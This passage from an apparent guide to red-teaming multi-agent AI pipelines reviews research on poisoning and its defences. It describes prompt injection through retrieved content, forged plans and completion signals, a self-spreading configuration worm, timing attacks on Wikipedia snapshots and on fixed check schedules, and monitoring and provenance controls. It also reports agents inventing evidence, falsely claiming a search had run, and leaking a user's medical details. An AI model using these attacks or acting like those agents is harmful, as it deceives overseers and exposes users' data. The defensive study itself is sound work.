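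Even a test for similar meaning can miss an agent's use of a false fact. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false statement if its output implies the statement, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without it. Mentioning the statement only to reject it does not count. By this definition, an analyst that recommends a supplier because of a false delivery date has adopted the date, even if the recommendation never mentions it. Comparing a run that uses the true quotation with one that uses the false quotation would reveal this.

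Sometimes the team has to work backward from a wrong payment to its source. Wang did this by comparing the words in each outgoing message with everything the agents had read earlier. The method found the right source in all 22 compromised runs for which Wang reports results, though these all involved the same short task. *AgentTracer* (2026) instead uses the agent's recorded reasoning to reconstruct which decisions led to which tool calls. It is less effective without this record, so an owner should check what reasoning its model provider makes available before relying on this approach.

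### Tests that change what they measure

Asking each agent to explain what it checked would make the log easier to read, but it can also change the result. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026), whose firm Senthex sells a firewall for language models, ran five agents that turned requests from outside into working software. One of them scanned the proposed code for security problems. When the scanner's instructions described it as the only security control, asking it to state what it had checked raised the share of malicious changes it blocked from 20% to 44%. Asking made no difference when the instructions described it as one of several controls.

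Sidot avoided the problem by attaching a flag to everything derived from the outside request. The agents could not read the flag, so it could not influence them. This is a simple version of the origin tags in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

The same study shows the value of removing one agent at a time. The attacker requested code that would send out secret data and falsely claimed that the security team had approved it. The scanner let about 80% of these changes through, and some agents cited the false approval when they passed the code on. Only four of 40 runs (10%) ended with the malicious code in use, compared with 35% to 55% without the scanner. Blocking a fifth of the changes would by itself reduce a 35% rate only to 28%, so either the scanner also affected the other agents or chance played a part. Sidot reports that the developer agent sometimes removed the secret data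 after the scanner objected, an effect that the scanner's blocking rate does not measure.

The evidence that the false claim of approval helped the attack is weaker than Sidot's summary suggests. With the scanner in place, requests with the claim succeeded in four of 40 runs and requests without it succeeded in two of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A pipeline of ten agents

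Bappy and colleagues tried to measure how far an attack travels through a larger pipeline. They started from 147 recorded benchmark runs, in which people had labelled 836 errors. They judged that an attacker could have caused 452 of these, in 108 runs, although none of the 836 came from an attack. In one run, for instance, an agent claimed that its search agent had found something, although no search had taken place. Such cases show that later agents don't check what they receive, but not how often an attacker could exploit this.

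They sorted these failures into four classes, each of which exploits one of three boundaries that they argue current pipelines don't verify. The content boundary separates outside data from instructions. The delegation boundary separates the plan one agent announces from the steps the others carry out. The identity boundary separates an agent from any other process that answers in its place.

They then built a pipeline with an orchestrator, a planner, two researchers, an analyst, a coder, a reviewer, a critic, a summariser and a validator. They ran it with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and attacked it in four ways, one for each class of failure.

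| Attack | Boundary | What counts as success | Success rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | Content | The text passes through at least two handoffs without a warning | 61–72% |
| False plans and review verdicts | Delegation | The orchestrator commits to the false result without verifying it | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is complete | Delegation | The score for following the plan falls below 0.5 | 81–86% |
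| Substitute agents | Identity | Later agents accept and forward the substitute's output | 76–78% |

The paper calls instructions in retrieved content the most effective attack, but that attack has the lowest success rate. "Most effective" may refer to the damage it caused, since accuracy fell furthest under this attack, or one of the figures may be wrong. The four rates measure different events, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

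The reported number of runs also doesn't match the number of tasks. Bappy and colleagues report 1,080 attack runs on 20 tasks, with three variants of each attack. But four attacks, three variants, three models and 20 tasks make 720 runs. Using 30 tasks would give 1,080 attack runs and would also match the 90 clean runs on three models, so the figure of 20 tasks is probably wrong.

The pipeline answered 80% of tasks correctly on clean runs, and every attack lowered that rate substantially. After a successful attack with planted content or false completion signals, the pipeline got back to a correct result less than 10% of the time with every model. The highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the attackers had substituted agents. The pipeline had a reviewer, a critic and a validator to catch errors, so an owner should measure what such agents catch before relying on them.

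Planted content and false verdicts travelled through four to six handoffs. False completion signals averaged fewer than two because they made the pipeline skip the remaining agents. A low number of handoffs can therefore mean either that something stopped the attack early or that the attack caused agents to be skipped. To distinguish these cases, the red team needs to record which agents should have run as well as which did.

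### A live network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted in a forum, exchanged messages and traded goods. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models and had weeks of shared history when the tests began.

In one test, the attacker sent a single message that asked an agent to disclose private data and forward the request to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. It used more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for. A later post by some of the same researchers says that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but that figure seems to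 be the number of calls.

Six out of six doesn't show that agents almost always comply, because if each had independently complied 61% of the time, all six would have done so in about one test in 20. How far a message spreads depends heavily on the compliance rate. When each agent forwards a message to only one other, the first refusal ends the chain, so at 80% compliance only about a quarter of chains would get through six agents. The message can keep spreading with only a quarter of agents complying if each one that complies forwards it to five others.

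In another test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, but the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Some of the other agents invented evidence, including a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes.

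The attacker also created three accounts with official-sounding names. Each separately contacted the same agent about a fictitious audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. The agent checked with them, then disclosed who it had been corresponding with and summarised the conversations. Another agent added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. Microsoft Research reports that "many agents complied" but gives no rate. In the valve pipeline, the equivalent test would be a false certificate backed by two websites that the red team also controls.

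The test most relevant to tracing used an unwitting intermediary. The attacker told one agent that its job was to help a second agent settle in, ask about its set-up and report back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the attacker's message, and over five messages the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. Nothing in the questionnaire pointed to the attacker, so a search for the original wording would have failed at the first handoff. Only a record of who had sent messages to whom, and when, could connect the questionnaire to the attacker.

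Some agents resisted. One rejected the three false auditors, saying "a chorus is not a credential". Another wrote a post about privacy that became popular, and agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research presents this as an early sign of collective defence, which is plausible, though the test had no comparison group. Here, text in a shared source changed what other agents did, which is also how the poison spreads. One attack on a live network can therefore alter the result of the next, as in the repeated memory tests.

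### How the layout affects spread

Xie and colleagues modelled how one false statement spreads when agents are arranged in different ways. In their model, every agent that holds the statement has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. If an agent reads from k others that all hold it, the chance that it adopts the statement in that round is 1 − (1 − β)^k. They fitted β to observed runs in each layout:

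| Layout | Fitted β | Agents holding the false statement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Star: all messages go through one central agent | 0.67 | 100% |
| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 92% |
| Chain with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 82% |
| Mesh: agents exchange messages freely | 0.37 | 98% |

In the mesh, a single message was much less persuasive than in the chain, but agents received the claim from several neighbours. An agent with three neighbours that hold the claim has a 75% chance (1 − 0.63³) of adopting it in one round. The claim spread more slowly in the mesh than in the star but reached nearly as many agents. Because β differs by layout, the values fitted to these runs may not predict what happens in another pipeline.

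The model also gives an early warning of growth when β × ρ > δ, where δ is the share of agents that drop the statement in each round and ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages circulate. In a strictly one-way chain like the valve buyer's pipeline, nothing circulates and ρ is zero, so the condition is never met. A false price can still reach every agent once, which is enough to cause a wrong payment. Everything in such a pipeline passes through the extractor, so the team can identify this weak point without the model and should test that agent most heavily.

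### Is the weakness in the architecture or the models?

Bappy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is a property of the pipeline's architecture, and that changing the model makes only a marginal difference. They support this with a formula in which an attack's success depends on how often messages between agents break one of the boundaries, with no term for the model. But the models write those messages and decide what to do with them, so the model still affects the result.

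The paper's measurements are a better argument, since success rates differed more between attacks than between models. The paper reports a largest difference of 7 percentage points between models and 25 between attacks. But its success rates for planted content, 61% and 72%, differ by 11 points between models. The 25-point difference can't apply to every model, because the model with the 72% rate has a gap of at most 14 points between planted content and false completion signals.

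Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the most robust model under every attack, followed by Kimi K2.5 and then GPT-5 mini. This consistent order would be surprising if the model hardly mattered. The rates differed most for planted content, which a model has a chance to recognise as a stranger's instruction. They differed by only two to five points for the other three attacks, in which the researchers put false verdicts, signals or agents directly into the pipeline. A model can't easily reject a forged message that looks like a genuine one, so the results of those three attacks were always likely to support the architectural explanation.

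The clearest evidence for using stronger models comes from a simulated market at Microsoft. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had a buyer agent haggle with a seller agent over coffee beans. The buyer used some of 30,000 strange negotiating tactics that a model had derived from Wikipedia articles. The seller failed if it accepted less than the beans were worth to it, which happened in 17.1% of negotiations with Qwen3-4B, a small model, but in only 0.5% with GPT-5 and 0.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The set-up was the same for all three, so the difference comes from the models.

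Part of that difference may be ordinary bad bargaining, because the post gives a clean baseline only for GPT-5, which made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds without the tactics. The test also had just two agents, and the attacker spoke to the seller directly. It shows that better models resist manipulation by an outside agent, but it doesn't show that they would question a false price from an agent they work with.

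*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both positions. Its attack, originally called ClawWorm, gets an OpenClaw agent to save the attacker's instructions in its main configuration file. The agent then runs them at the start of every session and passes them to other agents it meets. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, and spread through up to five agents in succession. The models differed sharply in how well they resisted, but when the instructions arrived in a skill package, the attack succeeded in 82% of trials and got past every model. OpenClaw's own isolation setting, which restricts what an agent can reach, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

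The model has a large effect on how often an agent accepts a given piece of poisoned data, but the architecture determines which agents receive it, whether they can tell where it came from, and how much damage they can do if they act on it. A better model therefore helps, but it can't make up for a payments agent that has no way to check an account number. Most of these multi-agent results also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The newest models do much better in single-agent tests, but there is little published evidence of how they handle messages forged to look as if they came from another agent.

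An owner can measure both effects on its own pipeline. In the valve pipeline, the red team could run the same 100 poisoned orders with the current models, then again with a stronger model in one position at a time, which takes 600 runs in total for five agents. Testing every combination of old and new models would take 3,200 runs. If a stronger extractor cuts the success rate from 60% to 10%, while a stronger payments agent cuts it only to 50%, the extractor is the better upgrade to pay for. If no replacement helps much, the owner can next change what the agents can verify or do.

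## Setting how often to check the sources

Even with stronger models and better safeguards, some poison will get into a pipeline, and the damage it does often depends on how long it stays there. The monitoring interval is the time between checks of a source or of the pipeline's behavior. A red team can help the owner choose this interval by measuring how reliably the existing checks catch poison and how much harm the poison does before it is caught.

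### Measuring detection

The team plants marked test records without warning the monitoring staff, then logs which records each check catches and when. Suppose the valve buyer's red team plants 20 records, and the first check after each planting catches 16 of them. The detection rate per check is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%. If the checks had caught 80 of 100 records, the interval would be 71% to 87%.

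If the team plants all 20 records on one morning, the staff may find one, become suspicious and search for the rest. The team would then learn little more from 20 results than from one, so it is better to spread the records over several weeks. The team should plant them at random times, because planting them just before each check would make the delay before detection look too short. The team also needs a separate detection rate for each kind of poison. If the checks caught all ten hidden instructions but only six of the ten false facts, the owner should use 60% when planning for forged invoices, which contain false facts.

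A detection test needs the real monitoring staff, but it can sometimes use a copy of the pipeline. The team runs the poisoned orders on the copy and sends its alarms to the queue that the staff normally watch. The team can then see how the staff respond to alarms without risking a real payment, though this test doesn't cover other ways of discovering poison, such as a supplier's phone call about an unpaid bill.

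The test records should leave traces that look ordinary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), by Australia's cyber security agency and five others from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a fictional procurement agent much like the valve buyer's. An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and detection takes longer. A test record that produces an error message would be much easier to catch than this attack.

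To measure detection delay, the team notes when each poisoned record arrived, when a check flagged it, and when a person recognised it as poison. Flagging an invoice within a minute helps little if nobody reads the alert until days later. The team also has to include the records nobody finds. Suppose staff find 16 of 20 poisoned records after an average of six hours, and the other four are still undiscovered 72 hours after they arrived, when the team stops tracking them. The average delay is six hours for the records staff found, but at least 19 hours for all 20.

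### From a detection rate to an interval

The calculation here is an illustration with invented figures, not an established standard. Suppose checks run every T hours, and each one catches a given piece of poison with chance d. Poison that arrives at a random moment waits T/2 hours, on average, for the next check. Catching it takes 1/d checks on average, so it survives for a further 1/d − 1 intervals. The average detection delay is therefore

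T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

At d = 0.8 the delay is three quarters of an interval, and at d = 0.4 it is two intervals.

Checks also cost money. If each check costs c, poison arrives a times per hour, and each poisoning does L of damage per undetected hour, the expected total cost per hour is

c/T + aLT(1/d − 1/2)

The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as the interval grows. The second is the damage, which rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the cheapest interval:

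T = √(c / (aL(1/d − 1/2)))

Suppose a check costs $20, poison does $500 of damage per undetected hour, and a = 0.001, or about one poisoning every six weeks.

| | Checks catch 80% | Checks catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest interval | 7.3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Average detection delay | 5.5 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Cost of checks, per hour | $2.74 | $4.47 |
| Expected damage, per hour | $2.74 | $4.47 |

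A check with a 40% detection rate should be run more often than one with an 80% rate, though poison will still last longer under the weaker check. Total cost is about $30,000 a year higher with the weaker check, so its owner should pay at most that much per year to raise the detection rate to 80%.

In the formula, L depends on the attack success rates from the red team's other tests. If the pipeline places one order an hour, a poisoned note spoils 2% of orders, and each spoiled order costs $25,000, then L is $500. If a stronger extractor halves the share of spoiled orders, L falls to $250 and the cheapest interval between checks grows from 7.3 to 10.3 hours.

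The cost of a check should include the time staff spend on false alarms. If one check in ten raises a false alarm that takes $100 of staff time to resolve, c rises to $30 and the interval to 8.9 hours. An automated check that costs 20 cents in total would be worth running every 44 minutes.

A red team can't measure a, because it depends on how many people want to attack the pipeline, and the owner's incident records include only the attacks that somebody noticed. The interval depends on the square root of a, so moderate errors matter little. A guess that is four times too low doubles the interval and raises the total cost by 25%, while one that is 100 times too low makes the cost about five times as high. Uncertainty about the detection rate matters even less here, since the range from 56% to 94% gives intervals between 5.6 and 8.4 hours. The choice between checking every seven hours and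 every eight therefore makes little difference, but the choice between daily and monthly checks can matter a lot.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- Poison arrives at random times, unrelated to the schedule of checks.
- Every check has the same chance of catching it, even if earlier checks missed it.
- Damage begins when the poison arrives and grows steadily.
- Discovery ends the damage at once. (A fixed repair time would add to the cost without changing the best interval.)

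Poisoned memory often does no damage until an agent retrieves it, so regular checks have more time to catch it. If a false note sits unused for ten days and each daily check has a 40% chance of catching it, the chance of catching it before it does harm is 1 − 0.6^10, or more than 99%. This assumes the checks are independent of each other.

### When regular checks fail

Repeated checks often miss the same poison, because the same software looks for the same signs every time. Suppose a filter always recognises 80% of poison and never recognises the other 20%. A hundred checks will catch no more than the first did. If each check instead had an independent 80% chance of catching each piece of poison, three checks would catch about 99%.

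The red team can look for such a blind spot by leaving the missed records in place. In the example, the first check missed four of 20 records. If the next check had an independent 80% chance of catching each of the four, it would miss them all less than 0.2% of the time. If it does miss them all, checking more often probably won't help, and the owner needs a different kind of check. ASD's ACSC recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs.

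Regular checks also fail when a single action does all the damage. If the pipeline pays an invoice ten minutes after it arrives, a check every 7.3 hours will nearly always come after the money has gone. Poison can also spread too quickly for regular checks to catch. In Microsoft Research's test, a message circulated for over twelve minutes. The same schedule would have had about a 3% chance of checking during that time. The six agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

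In these cases the pipeline needs a check before it acts. Truong-Le and colleagues class human approval of sensitive actions as containment, a control that limits the effects of an attack that has already succeeded. For example, a person who phones a supplier to confirm an account number can stop a false payment even if every earlier filter missed the forged invoice.

The owner can estimate which actions justify the cost of a check. Suppose poisoned data redirects one payment in 1,000, and a phone call costs $16 and stops 80% of the redirected payments. A call then saves 0.08% of the payment on average, so it pays for itself on payments above $20,000. If payments to a new account number are ten times as likely to be redirected, calls about those are worthwhile above $2,000.

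ASD's ACSC recommends human approval before any high-impact action, and wants system designers or operators to decide which actions need it, not the agent. It also warns against checking permissions only when the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is out of date. (Its general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out letting one pay invoices unsupervised.)

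### Checks triggered by events

An event-triggered check runs when something changes, for example when a tool's description differs from the approved version, a supplier sends new bank details or an agent saves a note. If the check works, it catches poison almost as soon as it arrives. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2011), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several events that could justify an unplanned assessment, including security incidents, new information about threats and significant changes to a system. A pipeline's owner might add a change of model to that list, since poison that didn't affect the old model may affect the new one.

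Some changes produce no signal, such as a supplier's unannounced edit to its website, and the pipeline would have to fetch the page again to find them. Some triggers also fire too often. An alarm for every changed entry in the public MCP registry, for instance, would mostly report routine updates.

An event-triggered check also gets only one chance at each piece of poison, so it is best backed up by a scheduled check. If event-triggered checks catch 70% of poison on arrival, only 0.0003 poisonings per hour are left for the scheduled checks, and their calculated optimal interval grows from 7.3 to 13.3 hours. That is probably too long, because the poison that gets past the first check is likely to be harder to catch.

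### Checks at random times

A fixed schedule is a weakness if the attacker knows it. A supplier could post a false price just after a check and remove it before the next one. Suppliers may be able to work out the schedule from their own server logs, which can record when the pipeline's software visits their websites.

Running the checks at random times removes this advantage but increases the average delay. If checks happen completely at random, with an average gap of T hours, the average delay is T/d. In the example with d = 0.8, the average delay rises from 5.5 to 9.1 hours for the same number of checks, because some gaps are very long.

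A better method is to divide the day into equal periods and run one check at a random moment in each. The average delay is then T(1/d − 1/2 + d/12), which is 6.0 hours in the example, only about half an hour longer than with a fixed schedule. A false price that stays up for one hour within a 7.3-hour period would have an 11% chance of being detected, but a supplier who tried this 20 times would have a 90% chance of being caught at least once.

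### A predictable snapshot of Wikipedia

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how a predictable schedule can be a weakness in the copies of Wikipedia that many developers use to train language models. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But in an attack the researchers call frontrunning, someone who knows when Wikipedia will copy an article edits it just beforehand. The false text then stays in that copy, or snapshot, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later.

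The timing of Wikipedia's snapshots was easy to predict. English Wikipedia made them on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order, which took nearly a day, and they ran at about the same speed each time. An attacker could therefore estimate when the programs would reach an article by taking the new start time and adding how long they had taken to reach that article in the previous snapshot. To find the earlier times, the researchers compared the edits that each snapshot contained with those it had missed. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best later estimate of the true time.

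The attacker must edit an article before the program reaches it, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to respond. About 32% of corrections took more than an hour. From the prediction errors and correction times, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other Wikipedias they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates.

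"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes two changes to the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order. Corrections took 2.5 hours on average, so if the copying is spread randomly over 24 hours, a malicious edit has only about a 10% chance of being on the page when it is copied. The second is to hold the snapshot for a while and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot.

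Neither change is a complete defence. An attacker can choose articles that few people watch, restore a removed edit, or make a falsehood too subtle for moderators to notice. The average correction time can also mislead. Half of the corrections came within about five minutes, but slow ones raised the average to 2.5 hours, and an attacker would look for those slow cases.

The valve buyer could use both ideas. Its collector could visit suppliers' websites in random order and at random times, and the pipeline could hold any new account number for 24 hours before paying it. With checks every 7.3 hours, at least three would run during the hold. If each check had an independent 80% chance of catching a false number, fewer than 1% would get through. However, some honest suppliers would have to wait a day for their money.

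The same paper describes a second attack, split-view poisoning, that exploits the delay between reviewing data and using it. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of the domains expire after the list is published. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different images at the approved addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections. They propose publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that users can reject altered copies.

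Most changes on the web are benign. In one collection from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes. A pipeline that raised an alarm for every changed file would overwhelm its staff.

### Official guidance on frequency

NIST's 2011 guide, which covers federal information systems in general, sets no fixed intervals. It lists factors for each organisation to weigh, and most of them correspond to terms in the formula:

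| What NIST considers | Term | Effect on frequency |
|---|---|---|
| How often the thing under check changes, and current threats | a | More changes or threats call for more frequent checks |
| How serious a failure would be, and known weaknesses | L | Greater expected damage calls for more frequent checks |
| Available staff and automation | c | Cheaper checks can run more often |

The guide also supports changing the interval after a red-team test. It advises organisations to monitor a control with a known weakness more often until they fix it, and to consider a temporary or permanent increase in frequency when someone develops an attack on technology they use. NIST has no direct equivalent of d, but it warns that collecting measurements through unassessed controls is "equivalent to using a broken or uncalibrated scale".

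In a bulletin on the same guide, NIST (2011) defined "continuous" monitoring as monitoring often enough to support decisions about risk, which doesn't have to mean at every moment. *CA-7 Continuous Monitoring*, a control in NIST's general catalogue, includes an option to analyse trends and decide from "empirical data" whether the monitoring frequency needs to change. Detection rates and delays from a red-team test are data of this kind.

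Newer guidance for AI is no more specific about numbers. ASD's ACSC recommends real-time monitoring of agents, automatic alerts or pauses when they behave unusually, and regular red-team exercises, but gives no interval for any of these. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) reports on three CAISI workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It lists the right frequency as an open question, along with whether time or events should determine it. One participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

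NIST is also adapting its control catalogue to AI in a project now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). A September executive order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans separate versions for single agents and multi-agent systems, which may eventually give owners more concrete guidance.

None of these documents describes an organisation that changed a monitoring interval because of a red-team finding. Carlini and colleagues come closest, since they identified a weakness in a schedule and proposed a remedy. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Carlini's team had more success with its other proposal, as six of the image collections began publishing hashes.

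## Choosing integrity checks for data, memory and tools

Checking a source more often helps only if the check can detect the kind of poison involved. An integrity check tests whether data, memory or a tool is what it should be, and whether anyone has altered it without permission. Most checks cover one narrow property. If a supplier sends the valve buyer a forged invoice, a check for later alterations will pass it every time, because nobody has altered the invoice since it arrived. The owner therefore has to match each check to what the red team found and know what the check can't detect.

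### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When an employee approves a contract upload, the valve buyer's software calculates the contract's hash and stores it where people who can edit contracts cannot change it. Before the analyst agent reads the contract, the software calculates the hash again and compares the two. A match shows that the file is the one the employee approved, but not whether its payment terms were correct.

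A digital signature also identifies who issued the file. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software hashes the file and uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file and the key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a new signature.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the supplier's key signed exactly this text. A dishonest supplier can sign a false safety certificate, and software that doesn't also check the date will accept last year's price list because its signature is still valid. A thief with the key can sign anything. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

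The most detailed official guidance on these methods is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Much of it concerns training data, but the same methods work for a document store. It recommends using hashes to detect changes in storage and transit, signing each original, and having whoever revises it sign the revision. A signed, append-only ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones, prevents any one person from secretly rewriting the history. The guidance also recommends signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

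NSA says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, help to establish authenticity but can't by themselves show that the content is true. Truong-Le and colleagues similarly point out that a signed tool may still have a malicious description.

### Pinning tools

Pinning a tool means fixing the exact version that the pipeline may use. For a package that runs on the firm's own machines, the software stores the version number and a hash of the code. For a tool on someone else's server, it stores a hash of the tool's definition (its name, description and parameters). If the hash has changed when the software next fetches the definition, it blocks the tool until a person approves the new version.

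This stops a rug pull in which the provider rewrites an approved description. It doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the owner approved it. The provider can also change what the tool does on its own server without changing the description, so the hash stays the same. For the valve buyer's currency tool, the software could catch some of these changes by comparing the tool's exchange rates with a second provider's.

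There is little measured evidence on pinning itself. In *ProbeID*, a related check on the server's identity prevented most of the corrupted calls. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested a medical application in which a policy listed the tools each agent could call. The list would block any new tool from a compromised server. But Kearns notes that it would miss a change to a tool already listed, and the study did not test pinning.

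The main drawback of pinning is the staff time needed for approvals. Harmless changes to tools are so common that most alerts will concern routine updates. Showing the reviewer only the changed words should make approval quicker and more careful. Pinning also keeps old security flaws in place until somebody approves the update that fixes them. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) advises validating third-party tools before deployment. With pinning, the owner repeats that validation at each change.

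### Quarantine for new data

Quarantine keeps new data away from the agents until software or a person has examined it. In a document store, new uploads can go into a separate collection that the agents don't search. The NSA recommends examining a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, signing it on entry, and not storing anything suspicious. Quarantine gives other checks time to run, but doesn't by itself show that the data is safe.

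Automated filters may catch little during that time. The filter in Kearns's application compared each request with 55 typical injection phrases and measured how far it differed from normal requests. It rejected only two of 20 attacks hidden in the text fields of hospital records, but it rejected no legitimate requests in the accuracy test. The filter did not examine material that agents retrieved later, and a retrieved note containing the claim that earlier results were out of date fooled two of the five models.

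Quarantine works best for data that isn't needed right away. The valve buyer could let the analyst read a new quotation immediately, but quarantine any change to bank details or contract terms, and any new note in shared memory that came from outside text.

### Recording where memories came from

Signatures are less useful for memory because the agents write most of the notes themselves. When the valve buyer's extractor summarises a supplier's e-mail, the software signs the note with the extractor's key, and the signature is valid even if the note repeats a lie from the e-mail.

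Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, address this problem by recording each note's ancestry:

1. The software labels incoming content by its source, from trusted (the user's own request) to external (a stranger's web page).
2. When an agent saves a note, the software records the items in the model's input as the note's parents. Each parent gets a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the note.
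3. The note takes the least trusted label among the parents whose weight is above a threshold.
4. The software signs the note together with its label and adds it to an append-only log.
5. When an agent attempts a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the labels of the notes behind it. It refuses the action if one of them descends from an external source.

Agents can still use an untrusted note to answer a question, so the defence doesn't make memory useless. The main test compared it with two alternatives on three attacks:

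| Defence | Note from an unregistered writer | Poisoned note under the agent's own signature | Poison in the agent's summary of outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Stopped | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures and ancestry | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

These results come from scripted agents that always follow the poisoned instructions, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often a real attack would succeed. The trials with live models were small. With GPT-5.3 Codex and no defence, a poisoned summary triggered the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs. With MemLineage, it did so in none of 20 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. With GPT-5.4 mini, it triggered the action in 2 of 10 runs without MemLineage and none of 10 with it.

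The defence takes about 0.2 milliseconds to save a note and 0.7 milliseconds to check eight retrieved ones. Those times don't include running a second model to estimate the weights, which would add a model call for every saved note. The simplest version avoids that call by giving every item in the input a weight of 1, but it labels more notes as untrusted than necessary.

Ouyang and Hou found no wrongful refusals in four scripted harmless workflows. Wrongful refusals are harder to avoid when an agent has read both trusted and untrusted material before it acts, as the payments agent does with a signed contract and a supplier's e-mail. A rule that blocked every action with untrusted text in view refused all 13 legitimate actions of this kind. A finer rule traced the source of each parameter, such as the recipient of a payment, and replaced the attacker's value if a trusted one was available.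 It let the agent complete nine of the 13 actions and blocked the attacker's value every time.

The finer rule also helped on six banking cases from AgentDojo with GPT-5.3 Codex, reducing successful attacks from one to none and raising completed user tasks from two to five. However, the researchers took the trusted payment details from the benchmark's correct answers. A real pipeline would need its own reliable record of those details.

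MemLineage can fail if a note loses its link to the outside source. In one scripted example, the link to the first summary has a weight of 0.9, and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the note keeps its external label through four summaries but loses it at the fifth, and the software then treats it as trusted. Raising the threshold weakens the protection because the label disappears sooner.

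The attack also succeeded when an agent saved a note with no recorded parent, because the default setting treats such notes as trusted. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on them. It stopped the attack but also blocked an e-mail reminder that the user had saved directly. For an agent that makes payments, the stricter setting seems worth the inconvenience. A red team can test for this weakness by having the agents summarise a marked document five times in succession, then checking whether the last note still has the external label.

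Recording which earlier entries each memory entry came from is useful even after an attack succeeds. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes between the persistence of the original poisoned entry and its spread into new or rewritten ones. Deleting the original leaves the others in place, but software can use the recorded links to list them.

Some agents need to remember so little that their owner can restrict what they store. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends limiting memory to predefined values where possible, such as "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" for a weather assistant. The valve buyer could record each delivery as "on time" or "late" from its own warehouse data, so a supplier would have no free text to poison.

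### Detecting poison from an agent's actions

Another approach looks for suspicious patterns in the log of tool calls rather than in memory itself. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) studied attacks in which an agent retrieves a poisoned memory and then sends data to the attacker. When the agent could reach the poison only through a logged tool call, the log showed a retrieval before the agent sent the data in all 289 successful attacks.

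Harmless work follows the same pattern of retrieving and then sending, for example when an agent looks up a customer's address and sends an e-mail. Across 13 models, the false-alarm rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. Leong calculates that if one session in 100 contains an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms are genuine.

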